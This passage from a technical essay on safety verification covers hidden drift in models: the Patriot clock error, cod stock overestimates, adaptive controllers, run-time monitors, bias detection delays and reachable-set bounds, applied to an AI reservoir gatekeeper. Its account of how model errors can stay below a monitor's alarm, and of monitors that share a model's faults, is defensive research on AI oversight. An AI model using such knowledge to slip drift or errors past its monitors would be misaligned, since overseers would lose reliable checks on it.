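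A model that contains only the water level predicts every drawdown correctly. It also makes rapid drawdowns look like the safest actions, because they take the water furthest from the limit. An AI preparing for a storm would have good reason to choose them, and the gatekeeper would approve them with the widest margin of any action.

### A clock error that grew for 100 hours

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to an error that grew the longer the system ran.

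When the radar detected a possible Scud, the software used its velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The system then processed radar signals only from an area around that point, called the range gate, and an object found there counted as confirmed. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds with limited precision. The resulting error was proportional to the running time:

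| Hours of running | Clock error | Shift of range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 72 | 0.2472 s | 494 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

After about 20 hours of running, the target was outside the range gate, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances in the table imply a speed of about 2,000 m per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 m, which is still far too large to keep the target inside the gate.

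Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, traces the error to the number 0.1, which has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form. The computer's 24-bit version was too small by about one part in a million, which adds up to 0.34 seconds over 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds.

By itself this error should have been harmless, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and subtracting two times with almost the same error gives almost the right difference. But when programmers modified the software to handle fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion and did not use it everywhere it was needed. The program then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled and the whole accumulated error remained in the result.

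The model left out the accumulated clock error, which anyone could have calculated from the hours since the last restart. Each prediction used a time that showed how long the system had been running, but the software did not allow for an error that grew with that time. The radar could not correct the error either, because the range gate excluded signals from outside the predicted area, where a real Scud would have looked much like a false alarm.

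Correcting the error required a record of where targets actually appeared after the system had been running for many hours. Israeli commanders had such records because they attached external data recorders to their Patriots. US commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down.

On 11 February, the Army's Patriot Project Office received the Israeli data, which showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system loses a target when the shift reaches 50%, and at the same rate it would reach that point after 20 hours. The officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and changed the software, but they did not use the data to calculate how long a battery could safely run. They assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run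 times" without saying how long that was.

Rebooting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. A correct clock might not have saved the barracks, though. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Cod quotas and a more efficient fleet

The Patriot's operators had no regular check that could reveal the drift. The managers of the northern cod fishery, off Newfoundland and Labrador, received new observations every year and still overestimated the stock. The annual catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992.

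One of their main observations was the commercial catch rate, the amount of cod that boats caught for a given fishing effort. It depends on two things:

catch rate = q × stock size,

where q, the catchability, is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. Catch rates alone reveal only the product. If boats become 50% more efficient while the stock falls by a third, the catch rate stays the same.

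Before the fishery closed, the government scientists who assessed the stock described what had gone wrong. In *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, Baird, Bishop and Murphy (1991) write that the commercial catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet became more efficient. Part of the increase reflected real growth in the stock, which even their revised figures show growing about 2.5-fold between the mid-1970s and 1984.

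Research vessels also surveyed the stock, and the estimates from these surveys were always lower than those from catch rates. The assessors usually chose a figure about halfway between the two, though Baird and colleagues admit that this choice had no justification.

In 1986 the survey result jumped, so the two sources seemed to agree better. The high result was easier to believe because the low surveys of 1984 and 1985 were already doubted. The water had been unusually cold in those years, and some lightly fished flatfish had also declined in the surveys. The 1987 assessment put the biomass of cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes. A later assessment cut the estimate for 1986 to about 60% of the earlier figure.

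Each quota was therefore based on fresh data, but the model treated q as constant even though it was rising. To correct this, the assessors needed to either measure the fleet's changing efficiency or rely more on surveys that did not depend on the fleet.

The decline also showed in the survey tows. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* (1996) found that the share of tows with less than 100 kg of cod rose from 76% in 1981 to 97% in 1992, while the share with more than 500 kg stayed at about 1.5% until 1992. Boats that look for dense shoals could therefore keep finding them while most of the area emptied. Detecting this required looking at the full range of survey tows, because a fleet's average catch rate comes mostly from the places where it chooses to fish.

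Researchers dispute how much the overestimates contributed to the collapse. Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018) summarise the usual account, in which rising catch rates inflated the estimates as the stock fell, leading to quotas that were too high. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* agrees that catch rates inflated the estimates in some years, but finds no evidence that the assumed link between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

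The assessors' own account is good evidence that the estimates were too high. It also shows that the corrected estimate did not determine the quota. The revised assessment implied a 1989 catch of 125,000 tonnes under the usual rule, but the quota was 235,000 tonnes, a level expected to keep the stock at about the same size.

### Adaptive controllers that drift towards instability

Correcting a model from its residuals can itself cause hidden drift. An adaptive controller adjusts its settings while it runs so that the system it controls behaves like a chosen reference model. By the early 1980s, researchers had proved several such methods stable. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), such designs assume an "ideal case" in which, among other things, the model can represent the true system.

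Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, studied adaptive control when the model leaves out some of the system's dynamics. They designed a controller for a system with one state variable, then simulated it on a system with two additional state variables that responded quickly and were heavily damped. Every physical system has some fast dynamics like these, and engineers normally leave them out of their models.

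The controller computed its command as k_r times the target plus k_y times the measured output, and it kept adjusting k_r and k_y. The researchers held the target constant and added a regular oscillation to the measured output. The output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation, which an observer might have taken for normal operation, but k_y kept drifting until the system became unstable.

The drift comes from the adjustment rule, which changes k_y at a rate proportional to the measured output multiplied by the error. The oscillation appears in both, and a sine wave multiplied by itself is never negative, so its contributions all push k_y the same way instead of cancelling. A smaller disturbance delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. Halving the oscillation makes the drift a quarter as fast, which fits the finding that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square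 of the disturbance remaining in the output.

There was little warning in the output because different settings can produce the same output. According to the simulated system's equations, the steady output for a constant target is correct whenever k_r and k_y add up to 0.5. For example, they could be −0.5 and 1.0, or −15 and 15.5. In a commentary published with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Karl Johan Åström explains that disturbances make the settings drift along a line of such pairs.

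In the one-variable model, the system is stable for every value of k_y below 0.5. When we include the two missing variables, a standard stability test shows that the system becomes unstable once k_y falls below about −17. An engineer could read k_y from the controller's memory at any time, but if she relied on the one-variable model, she would have no reason to worry about such a low value.

Limiting the settings to a fixed range can prevent this failure. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proved that imposing such a limit with a projection algorithm keeps the system bounded for a class of missing dynamics that includes the 1985 example. The proof covers only that class, so the designer needs some idea of what the model leaves out.

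Rohrs and colleagues suggest varying the target to produce more informative readings, or switching to a backup controller known to be stable. Strong test signals reveal more about the system but also disturb it, and in the simulations they caused instability at the wrong frequency. Åström adds that a controller can stop adapting when its signals contain too little information.

More recent theory still limits how much a model may leave out. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability when the unmodelled part is below a threshold. A larger neural network may leave less unmodelled, but the paper notes that it can also respond more sharply to its inputs, which lowers the threshold.

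A gatekeeper that updates its model from residuals could drift in a similar way. If weeks of calm weather leave some combination of its parameters untested, small disturbances may change the parameters a lot without making the daily predictions worse. When the first storm comes, the gatekeeper would then be using a model that has changed since anyone verified it.

### Adding the missing variable

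Adding a state variable for the missing quantity worked for the reservoir's inflow because the missing centimetre appeared in every gauge reading. In the wear example, the residual is zero for 99 actions, so an added variable would keep its starting value until the part broke.

When there is a residual, the engineer still has to decide which variable caused it. Suppose the cod assessors had allowed q to change from year to year. A 10% rise in the catch rate could then mean 10% more fish or 10% more efficient boats, and the assessors could not tell which from catch rates alone. The survey could help, but only if they assumed that the research vessel's efficiency stayed constant.

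It is easy to attribute a discrepancy to the wrong variable. *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse* (Myers and Cadigan, 1994) describes an analysis that led assessors to blame the cod collapse on an increase in natural deaths. The analysis assumed that the survey's errors for different ages and years were independent. The earlier assessments give reason to doubt this, because the 1984 and 1985 surveys were too low for every age of fish and the 1986 survey was too high for every age, which suggests that something affected each survey as a whole.

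### Checking that quantities add up

Another remedy is to track conserved quantities. The change in a reservoir's volume must equal the inflow minus the outflow. If the surface covers 1 km² and the level is a centimetre lower than the measured flows predict, an engineer who has measured all the known flows can tell that 10,000 m³ of water went somewhere else. This check could reveal a leak through the embankment, and perhaps some of the damage that caused it.

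The check would not reveal weakened soil that still holds water, because strength is not a conserved quantity. It also depends on knowing every way water enters and leaves. If the engineer doesn't know about a stream that feeds the reservoir, its water could hide a leak of the same size.

The cod assessors also used a form of accounting, reconstructing past numbers from the catches of each generation at each age. This works best for generations that have mostly been caught or died, since fish still in the sea have not yet been counted. The estimates for recent years, which matter most for the next quota, depended heavily on the catch rates and surveys.

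### Inspections and resets

Direct inspection turns a hidden variable into an observed one. Suppose an inspector can measure the wear on the machine's part to within 0.1 and visits after every 20 actions, which add 0.2 to the wear. The machine can safely run until the next visit if the measured wear is below 0.7. To calculate that limit, the engineer has to know which part wears, how fast it wears and when it breaks. Pressure sensors inside an embankment can show how well the soil drains after a drawdown, but someone first has to suspect that drainage matters.

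An engineer who suspects that long use is dangerous but doesn't know why can run a spare machine ahead of the others. If the spare breaks at its hundredth action when the others have reached only their fiftieth, she learns the limit before they reach it. After Dhahran, the Patriot Project Office ran an endurance test to check that long run times caused no other problems. This method requires a spare that performs the same kinds of actions, and some systems, such as dams, have no spare.

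A reset can remove an error that nobody has identified. Replacing the worn part every 50 actions keeps the wear at or below 0.5, and restarting a Patriot every eight hours would have kept the shift at or below 55 m. But a reset affects only what it restores. Restoring a clean copy of an agent's disk removes the log files but doesn't undo messages the agent has already sent. The engineer also has to know how often to reset, and the Army's warning to Patriot users didn't include that interval.

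Many systems cannot be reset. Closing the cod fishery stopped commercial catches but did not bring back the fish, and Sustainable Fisheries UW reports that environmental factors may have hindered the recovery. During the closure, the assessment process began to include capelin, a small fish that cod eat. The government has since reopened the fishery and doubled the quota, a decision that some groups strongly dispute.

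If an engineer can't name the missing variable, she can still limit something likely to grow with it, such as operating hours or the number of actions between inspections. But she has to choose the right quantity. A yearly limit on the total volume released from the reservoir would do little to protect the embankment, because the AI could use the whole allowance in rapid drawdowns.

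## Can a system detect at run time that its model is wrong?

Engineers can limit operating hours without any sign that a model is wrong, but many model errors show up in the residual, the difference between a prediction and the next observation. A run-time monitor checks the residual after each prediction and, if it is too large, switches to a simpler fallback controller that the engineers trust.

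Suppose the residual at the reservoir's gauge normally has a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the monitor raises an alarm at 6 cm. Even a perfect model would cause a false alarm about once every 370 hours. Raising the limit to 10 cm would reduce false alarms to about one in 200 years, but the monitor would miss an 8 cm error about five times in six.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar monitor for AI systems. It would check whether incoming observations are consistent with the world model and, if they are not, disable the AI or switch to a trusted backup. The guarantee holds only if the model covers what the world actually does, and the monitor tests that condition while the system runs, so it is useful even to someone who has a guarantee, which some critics dispute. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) also recommends checking at run time how fresh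 the observations are and whether the backup could still take over.

### Deriving the check from the proof

A monitor that checks only the safety specification raises its alarm too late, for example after a tank has already overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex derives an earlier check from the model used in the safety proof. This check tests whether any run of the model could have led from the previous measured state to the current one.

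Suppose their water tank has a maximum of m = 100 litres, and the controller makes a new decision at least every τ = 10 seconds. The tank held x litres at the previous measurement. Now, t seconds later, it holds x⁺ litres, and the controller's chosen net flow was f litres per second. The measurements fit the model if

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/τ, x⁺ = x + f·t, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, and 0 ≤ t ≤ τ.

With 95 litres in the tank, the controller may choose a flow of at most 0.5 litres per second. If it chooses 0.4 litres per second for ten seconds, the tank should hold 99 litres. A reading of 99.5 litres would fail the check even though the tank has not overflowed.

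ModelPlex generates such formulas automatically. It starts from the claim that the model allows a change from the earlier state to the later one, and a theorem prover simplifies this claim as far as it can. The remaining formula depends on the actual measurements and becomes the run-time check. The theorem prover does the difficult reasoning in advance, so the running system only has to evaluate arithmetic.

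Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive measurements passes the check, the system is safe at the latest measurement. The number of steps doesn't matter, because each check tests only whether the model allows the change since the last measurement.

An exact check would fail as soon as the water rippled, so they also give a version of the model that allows bounded errors in the sensor, the flow and the clock. If the sensor can be wrong by 1 litre and the real flow can be 10% stronger than the controller ordered, the highest permitted flow at a reading of 95 litres falls from 0.5 to about 0.36 litres per second. This version lets the tank drain at any speed, so a leak, which cannot make the tank overflow, does not trigger an alarm.

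Comparing two measurements reveals a deviation from the model only after it has happened, so ModelPlex also checks each action before it takes effect. A controller monitor tests whether the verified controller could have chosen the action, and replaces it with a safe one if not. A prediction monitor tests whether the action would keep the system safe until the next measurement, even if the world deviated from the model by up to a stated amount.

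The engineers have to supply a limit on how far the world can depart from the model between measurements, and the proof relies on that limit being correct. If there is no limit, no controller can guarantee safety. ModelPlex can still detect deviations at the next measurement, but the fallback may not keep the system safe.

ModelPlex builds on an older design called Simplex, in which a monitor switches from an unverified controller to a trusted one. ModelPlex monitors do the same job, but they come with their own proof of correctness and check the physical response as well as the controller (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019). In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proofs to the executable program and tested the result on robot hardware. The whole system's safety then depends on whether the physical environment matches the model, which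 the monitors check as the robot runs.

### Drift that stays within the sensor's error

A monitor that allows for sensor error can miss a slow drift. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) shows this with an aircraft that measures another aircraft's speed to within 0.1 units. In the model, the other aircraft's speed is constant, so two readings can differ by at most 0.2. A simple monitor compares each reading with the previous one and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 0.2.

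Suppose the readings are 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. Each is only 0.15 above the last, so the monitor raises no alarm, however long the readings keep rising at this rate. If Δ is the sensor's largest error, then after n steps that all pass, the true value can differ from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1). With Δ = 0.1, that is 20.2 after 100 steps.

A better monitor keeps a range of values that fit all the readings so far. The first reading puts the speed between 0.40 and 0.60, and the second puts it between 0.55 and 0.75. If the speed is constant, it must lie between 0.55 and 0.60. The third reading puts the speed at 0.70 or higher, so no constant speed fits all three, and the monitor raises an alarm. It needs to store only the current range.

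This monitor will raise an alarm by the time the speed has moved more than 0.4 (four times the largest sensor error), however slowly the speed changes. That limit depends on the sensor measuring speed directly and on its error never exceeding a known maximum.

### How long does it take to detect a small bias?

Many sensors have random errors with no fixed maximum, and some measure only what each action adds to a total. Suppose an instrument below the dam measures how much of the river bank each release washes away, but nothing measures the total loss. The residuals vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 mm. The model also underestimates the loss by b = 0.01 mm per release on average.

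To detect the bias, the monitor can compare two explanations of the residuals, one in which they average zero and one in which they average b. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, a residual r adds

(2br − b²)/(2σ²)

to the evidence for a bias. This is the logarithm of how much more probable r is with the bias than without it. The monitor adds up the evidence from every release and raises an alarm when the total reaches ln(1/α). With that threshold, a model with no bias has a probability of at most α of *ever* causing a false alarm.

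If the bias is real, the average residual is b, so each release adds b²/(2σ²) to the evidence on average. The expected number of steps before the alarm is therefore about

2σ² ln(1/α)/b².

For α = 0.001 the threshold is 6.9, and each release adds 0.005 on average, so the alarm comes after about 1,400 releases. By then the bank has lost 14 mm more than the model predicted.

| Bias per step | Steps before alarm | Error accumulated by then |
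|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 14 | 1.4 mm |
| 0.01 mm | 1,400 | 14 mm |
| 0.001 mm | 138,000 | 138 mm |

At one release an hour, 138,000 steps take nearly 16 years. A bias ten times smaller takes a hundred times as long to detect, so it does ten times as much damage before the alarm.

In a run of fixed length T, the most harmful bias is the one that the monitor detects just as the run ends. A larger bias would trigger the alarm sooner, and a smaller one would add up to less. The accumulated error in this worst case is about

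σ√(2T ln(1/α)),

which is 12 mm for 1,000 releases and 118 mm for 100,000. Without a monitor, the error from a given bias grows in proportion to T. With one, the worst undetected error grows with the square root of T, which is much slower but still has no upper limit.

Cutting the false-alarm rate α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the detection delay. Halving the noise cuts the delay to a quarter.

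Detection usually takes longer than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the engineer knows the size of the bias in advance. If she tunes the monitor for a bias of 0.01 mm and the true bias is below 0.005 mm, the evidence for a bias falls on average and the alarm will probably never sound. If the residuals rise and fall together over several days, each one also adds less information than an independent residual would.

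A bias may also begin after the system has run correctly for months. By then the monitor would have a large total of evidence against a bias, which new evidence would first have to offset. The standard solution, the cumulative sum test, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. The delay stays about the same, but a false alarm is then certain eventually. A test for a bias of 0.01 mm with the same threshold would raise one about every 200,000 releases on average.

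Measuring the total loss would help far more than adjusting the test. If a surveyor could measure the bank to within a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, an unexpected loss of 0.5 mm would be easy to detect, whether it built up over 50 releases or 500. Without any measurement of soil loss, there is no residual, so no test will detect the bias.

### Becoming more cautious as errors grow

A monitor can respond before the model's error reaches an alarm threshold. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) developed a safety filter for robots that becomes more cautious as the world model's measured error grows.

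The filter uses a world model that compresses camera images into latent states. A learned value function scores each latent state, and a negative score means that the robot will fail whatever it does next. Before each action, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow the task policy's proposed action. If that state scores above a threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise a backup policy takes over. Like Goodall and Belardinelli's safety critic, the value function learns from the world model and can inherit its errors.

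To correct for this, the filter measures the distance between each predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next camera image. It uses these past errors to choose a radius, then searches the latent states within that radius of the next prediction and bases its decision on the worst score it finds. If the model has been accurate, the radius is small and the decision rarely changes.

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a method that adjusts a range of predictions so that the truth falls outside it at a chosen rate. Cao and Bansal chose a rate of 20%, so the method starts with the 80th percentile of past errors. With their settings, each error beyond the radius raises the percentile by 4 points and each error within it lowers the percentile by 1, so the changes balance when one error in five is beyond the radius. After about five errors in a row beyond the radius,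 the radius reaches a cap, which the researchers set from separate calibration runs. The filter also uses the cap at the start, when it has little data.

### A slippery car and a thrown tomato

Cao and Bansal first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. They trained the world model on 1,500 runs on normal ground, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast.

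One competing filter, UNISafe, treats a state as unsafe when the predictions of an ensemble of models disagree. The disagreement stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car hit the obstacle, and it was no higher inside the slippery zone than outside. The training data covered the car's positions, so the models probably all predicted the usual speed. The ensemble missed the error even though the car received a new image at every step, whereas the ensembles in the study by Berger and colleagues missed errors during long rollouts without new images.

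Another filter, ACoFi, adjusts its threshold when the value function's score is higher than a second estimate calculated one step later. Both numbers depend on what the value function learned from the faulty world model. The filter detected no problem for several steps after the car entered the zone, and the car crashed with this filter too. Cao and Bansal's filter measures prediction error, which rose sharply as the car entered the zone, and the backup policy steered the car away in time.

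In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The training data contained 1,714 safe and 1,286 failed runs. Under normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. The researchers then caused larger errors by changing the model's time step or delaying its camera images. Their filter completed the most tasks and failed much less often than ACoFi or a filter that did not adapt. UNISafe had even fewer failures but often stopped the robot from finishing. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than under normal conditions, partly because the task policy had not been trained to resume after an interruption.

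In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws with each of four filters under three conditions, 480 runs in total. Under normal conditions, every filter rescued many of the throws that would otherwise have failed. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter rescued many. When the camera images arrived ten steps late (about two-thirds of a second), the best competing filter rescued half as many throws as the new one. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but well within the 67 milliseconds available.

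These results are good evidence that measured error can reveal problems that disagreement between models does not. However, they are the developers' own results, and the hardware test used recorded actions. A robot choosing its own next action after each intervention might have behaved differently, as it did in the simulation where UNISafe kept stopping the arm.

### What the theorem guarantees

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings from the robot-arm simulation, there is at least a 95% probability that this happens on no more than

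30% + 17/T

of the steps in a run of T steps. The 30% consists of the 20% target and a further 10% for errors beyond the cap. For a run of 100 steps the limit is 47%, and for 1,000 steps it is about 32%. For runs of 24 steps or fewer it is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The settings for the real arm give a limit of 45% + 17/T, with a probability of at least 75%.

Even over a very long run, the error could exceed the radius on nearly a third of the steps. The theorem doesn't limit how large those errors are or when they occur, so one could come just as the vase starts to tip. Safety isn't guaranteed even when the error stays within the radius, because the filter relies on a learned value function and an approximate search for the worst score.

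The theorem also assumes that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. In practice, the new run has to come from the same conditions as the calibration runs, so a slippery floor that was absent from calibration violates the assumption. The filter can also violate it by making the robot take recovery actions that never occurred in the calibration runs. Without the cap, adaptive conformal inference would achieve its target rate in the long run for any sequence of errors, but the radius could become infinite, and the search would then include meaningless states.

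Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and "does not provide formal safety guarantees". It can respond to a new problem only after at least one bad prediction, and it does not add up small errors over time. A bias of 0.001 in noise of 0.1 would barely change the radius, even if it had already done a lot of damage.

### When the monitor shares the model's faults

A residual is only as reliable as the observation used to compute it. In Cao and Bansal's system, the world model's encoder produces each observed latent state from the image and the predicted latent state. If the encoder encodes an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one, as in the mazes that Hansen and Wang studied, the predicted and observed states may agree even though both are wrong.

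Wang and colleagues warn of such common-mode failures, in which a monitor, planner and recovery system fail together because they share sensors, latent states or clocks. At the reservoir, a slipping gauge could mislead both the gatekeeper and a monitor that relied on the same gauge. They recommend that designers list the assumptions behind each monitor's independence and test what happens when information degrades or a handover to the fallback fails. They also recommend measuring the share of time the system is available, since frequent false alarms could make a safe system useless.

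Even an independent monitor may detect an error too late for the fallback to help. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can preserve safety after a bad control decision, because the monitor can discard the decision before it takes effect. When the physical world deviates from the model, their proof requires the fallback to take over as soon as the deviation starts. But the monitor detects the deviation only at the next measurement, when the water may already be over the limit.

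## Can a cautious model replace an accurate one?

Engineers can allow for a deviation in advance by having the model predict a range of outcomes instead of a single one. Suppose the reservoir model predicts that the next level will be within 2 cm of its best estimate. That estimate is still 1 cm too low every hour, but the prediction is now correct because the true level is always inside the range. The gatekeeper approves a release only if the top of the range is below the flood limit.

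Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) argues that a safety guarantee needs a sound overapproximation, not an exact model. A sound overapproximation predicts a set of outcomes guaranteed to include the true one. In Ammann's example, a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. If that prediction is true, it proves that the temperature will not reach 50, even though it doesn't give the exact temperature.

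### A guarantee that does not weaken with time

Let X₀ be a set of states that contains the true starting state. To get X₁, we collect every state the model allows after the first action, starting from any state in X₀. Repeating this with each later action gives X₂, X₃ and so on. Researchers call Xₜ the reachable set after t steps.

If the model never excludes the true next state, then the reachable set X₁ contains the true state after one action, X₂ contains it after two, and so on. No step adds a chance of error, so the argument holds equally well for any number of actions T. If every state in every reachable set meets the specification, the true state does too.

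Over a long horizon, the sets widen and the cautious gatekeeper becomes more restrictive. In the reservoir with no gauge, the range widens by 2 cm an hour in each direction. After 50 hours, its top is 1 m above the best estimate, so the gatekeeper approves a release only if the best estimate is at least 1 m below the limit. After 200 hours, the gap has to be at least 4 m. The gatekeeper with a fixed 50 cm margin approved every release until the water reached the limit. The cautious gatekeeper keeps the village from flooding, but it wastes more and more water and may eventually be unable to approve any release.

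Soundness also protects against a planner that searches for the model's mistakes. If the predicted set contains the true outcome for every action, the gatekeeper will not approve an unsafe candidate, even if the planner searches through 100,000 of them.

Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes, argues that a guarantee about the world would need detailed and complete data on its initial conditions. Ammann replies that such data would be critical only for exact predictions. A gauge accurate to within 5 cm makes X₀ a range 10 cm wide.

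A sound model can also leave out detail. Dalrymple and colleagues define a sound abstraction, roughly, as a simplified model that allows for everything the real system can do. Suppose the model records the water level only in 10 cm bands. Near the edge of a band, a 1 cm error can put the predicted level in the wrong band, which total variation distance counts as complete disagreement. A sound abstraction predicts both neighbouring bands, and the gatekeeper checks both.

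The sets of possible outcomes have to be narrow enough for the gatekeeper to permit some useful actions. A model that allowed any outcome would still be sound, but the gatekeeper would then block every action.

### The wrapping effect

A reachable set can have a complicated shape, so software usually encloses it in a box, which needs only one range for each state variable. The box contains the whole set, so the prediction stays sound. But the box also contains states that the system cannot reach, and the software treats them as possible in the next step.

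Ramon Moore, a founder of interval analysis, described the consequences in 1966. Suppose the starting set is a square with 1 cm sides, and the system rotates every state by 45 degrees at each step. The true set stays a square of the same size, but after the first step it stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of √2 (about 1.41) cm. The second step rotates that larger box, and the new upright box around it has 2 cm sides.

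The sides grow by a factor of √2 at each step, as *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* also finds for this rotation. After 100 steps, they have grown by a factor of 2⁵⁰, to about 11 billion kilometres, although the true set has not grown. This is called the wrapping effect.

Ordinary machines can cause it too. If we plot an ideal pendulum's position against its velocity, in suitable units, the state moves around a circle, so a box of possible states rotates like the square. *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016) uses the pendulum as its example.

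*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives an example from signal processing. Each new value of a filter is 1.8 times the last value, minus 0.9 times the one before it, plus an input that varies slightly. The table compares one simulated run with the width of the range from simple interval arithmetic.

| Step | Simulated value | Width of computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.5 | 117 |
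| 20 | 9.2 | 323,000 |
| 50 | 15.0 | 6.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 14.1 | 1.1 × 10³³ |

The real filter settles near 14 because the subtraction damps its swings. Interval arithmetic treats the two previous values as unrelated, so it allows the more recent one to be at the top of its range while the other is at the bottom. The subtraction then widens the computed range instead of narrowing it. In the long run, the difference between two real runs shrinks by about 5% a step, while the computed range more than doubles with each step.

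A gatekeeper that used these ranges would soon block every action. The model would be sound and the system stable, so all of the unnecessary width in the ranges would come from the shape of the sets.

### Better shapes for the sets

One remedy is to enclose the set less often. Two 45-degree turns leave the square upright again, so software that encloses it in a box only after every second step adds no width. Revol tests a general version of this method, which combines enough steps into one for the widths to converge.

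Another remedy is to turn the box with the system. Rudolf Lohner's method stores a set as

X = x₀ + C·r + E,

where x₀ is the centre, r is a box, C is a matrix that sets the box's orientation, and E holds the remaining errors. *High-order Lohner-type algorithm for rigorous computation of Poincaré maps* (2022) uses this form for equations with time delays. For the rotating square, C turns by 45 degrees at each step and r stays the same size.

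Lohner's method takes more computation than methods that keep the same axes throughout. According to Revol, its work per step grows with the cube of the number of state variables, rather than the square. For a model with 1,000 variables, that could mean about a thousand times as much work.

Software can also cover the true set with many small boxes. Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, present an algorithm whose boxes extend beyond the set by no more than a chosen tolerance. They prove that the algorithm always finishes if every starting state has a unique solution over the whole period. Earlier methods gave correct results if they finished, but their developers rarely proved that they would finish.

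Covering a set with boxes takes much more computation as the number of variables grows. With ten boxes along each side, two variables require 100 boxes and ten variables require ten billion. Zhang and Yap reduce the work by covering only the edge of the set and then filling in the interior. On a model of predators and prey, their method was much faster than covering the whole set, even when its tolerance was ten times smaller.

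Better shapes remove only the artificial growth. If the system itself multiplies errors by 1.1 at each step, a range 0.01 wide must grow to about 138 wide after 100 steps to include every state the system could reach.

### Feedback that keeps the error in a tube

Changing the system, usually by adding feedback, can stop real growth in the error. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, takes the first action and plans again. Tube model predictive control adds a second controller that pushes the state back towards the planned path whenever it strays. The engineer then proves that the true state always stays within a fixed distance of the plan, so the possible paths form a tube around it.

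Suppose the reservoir's level can stray from the plan by up to 2 cm of new error an hour. Each hour, the controller reads the gauge and corrects half of the difference, releasing extra water if the level is too high and less if it is too low. Half of the old deviation remains, so L = 0.5, and up to 2 cm of new error arrives. The deviation can therefore never exceed

ε/(1 − L) = 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 cm.

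If the planned level always stays at least 4 cm below the limit, the true level never exceeds the limit, however long the plan is. Without feedback, a 50-hour plan would need a margin of 1 m.

The proof requires only a limit on the error in future gauge readings, not a prediction of the readings themselves. If the gauge can be wrong by up to 1 cm, each correction can be off by half of that. The error added each hour then rises to 2.5 cm, and the tube extends 5 cm on each side of the plan.

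A tube controller must also hold back some of the gates' capacity when it plans, so that it can correct deviations. To correct half of a 4 cm deviation, it must be able to release an extra 2 cm of water an hour. If the plan opens the gates fully before a storm, the controller can't make this correction, and the deviation could grow again when it matters most.

With several state variables, the choice of shape also affects the tube. Revol cites a result by Mayer and Warnke that upright boxes settle at a fixed size, whatever size they start at, if the growth factor is below 1 after every minus sign in the system's equations is changed to a plus. Revol's filter fails this condition even though it is stable. An engineer could likewise design feedback that controls the real system well but be unable to prove that it does using upright boxes.

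### Getting the error bound from data

A tube is sound only if the new error never exceeds ε, so the engineer needs the error's true maximum instead of its average. Set-membership identification estimates this maximum from data by assuming a bound on the measurement noise and rejecting every model that would need larger noise to explain the data.

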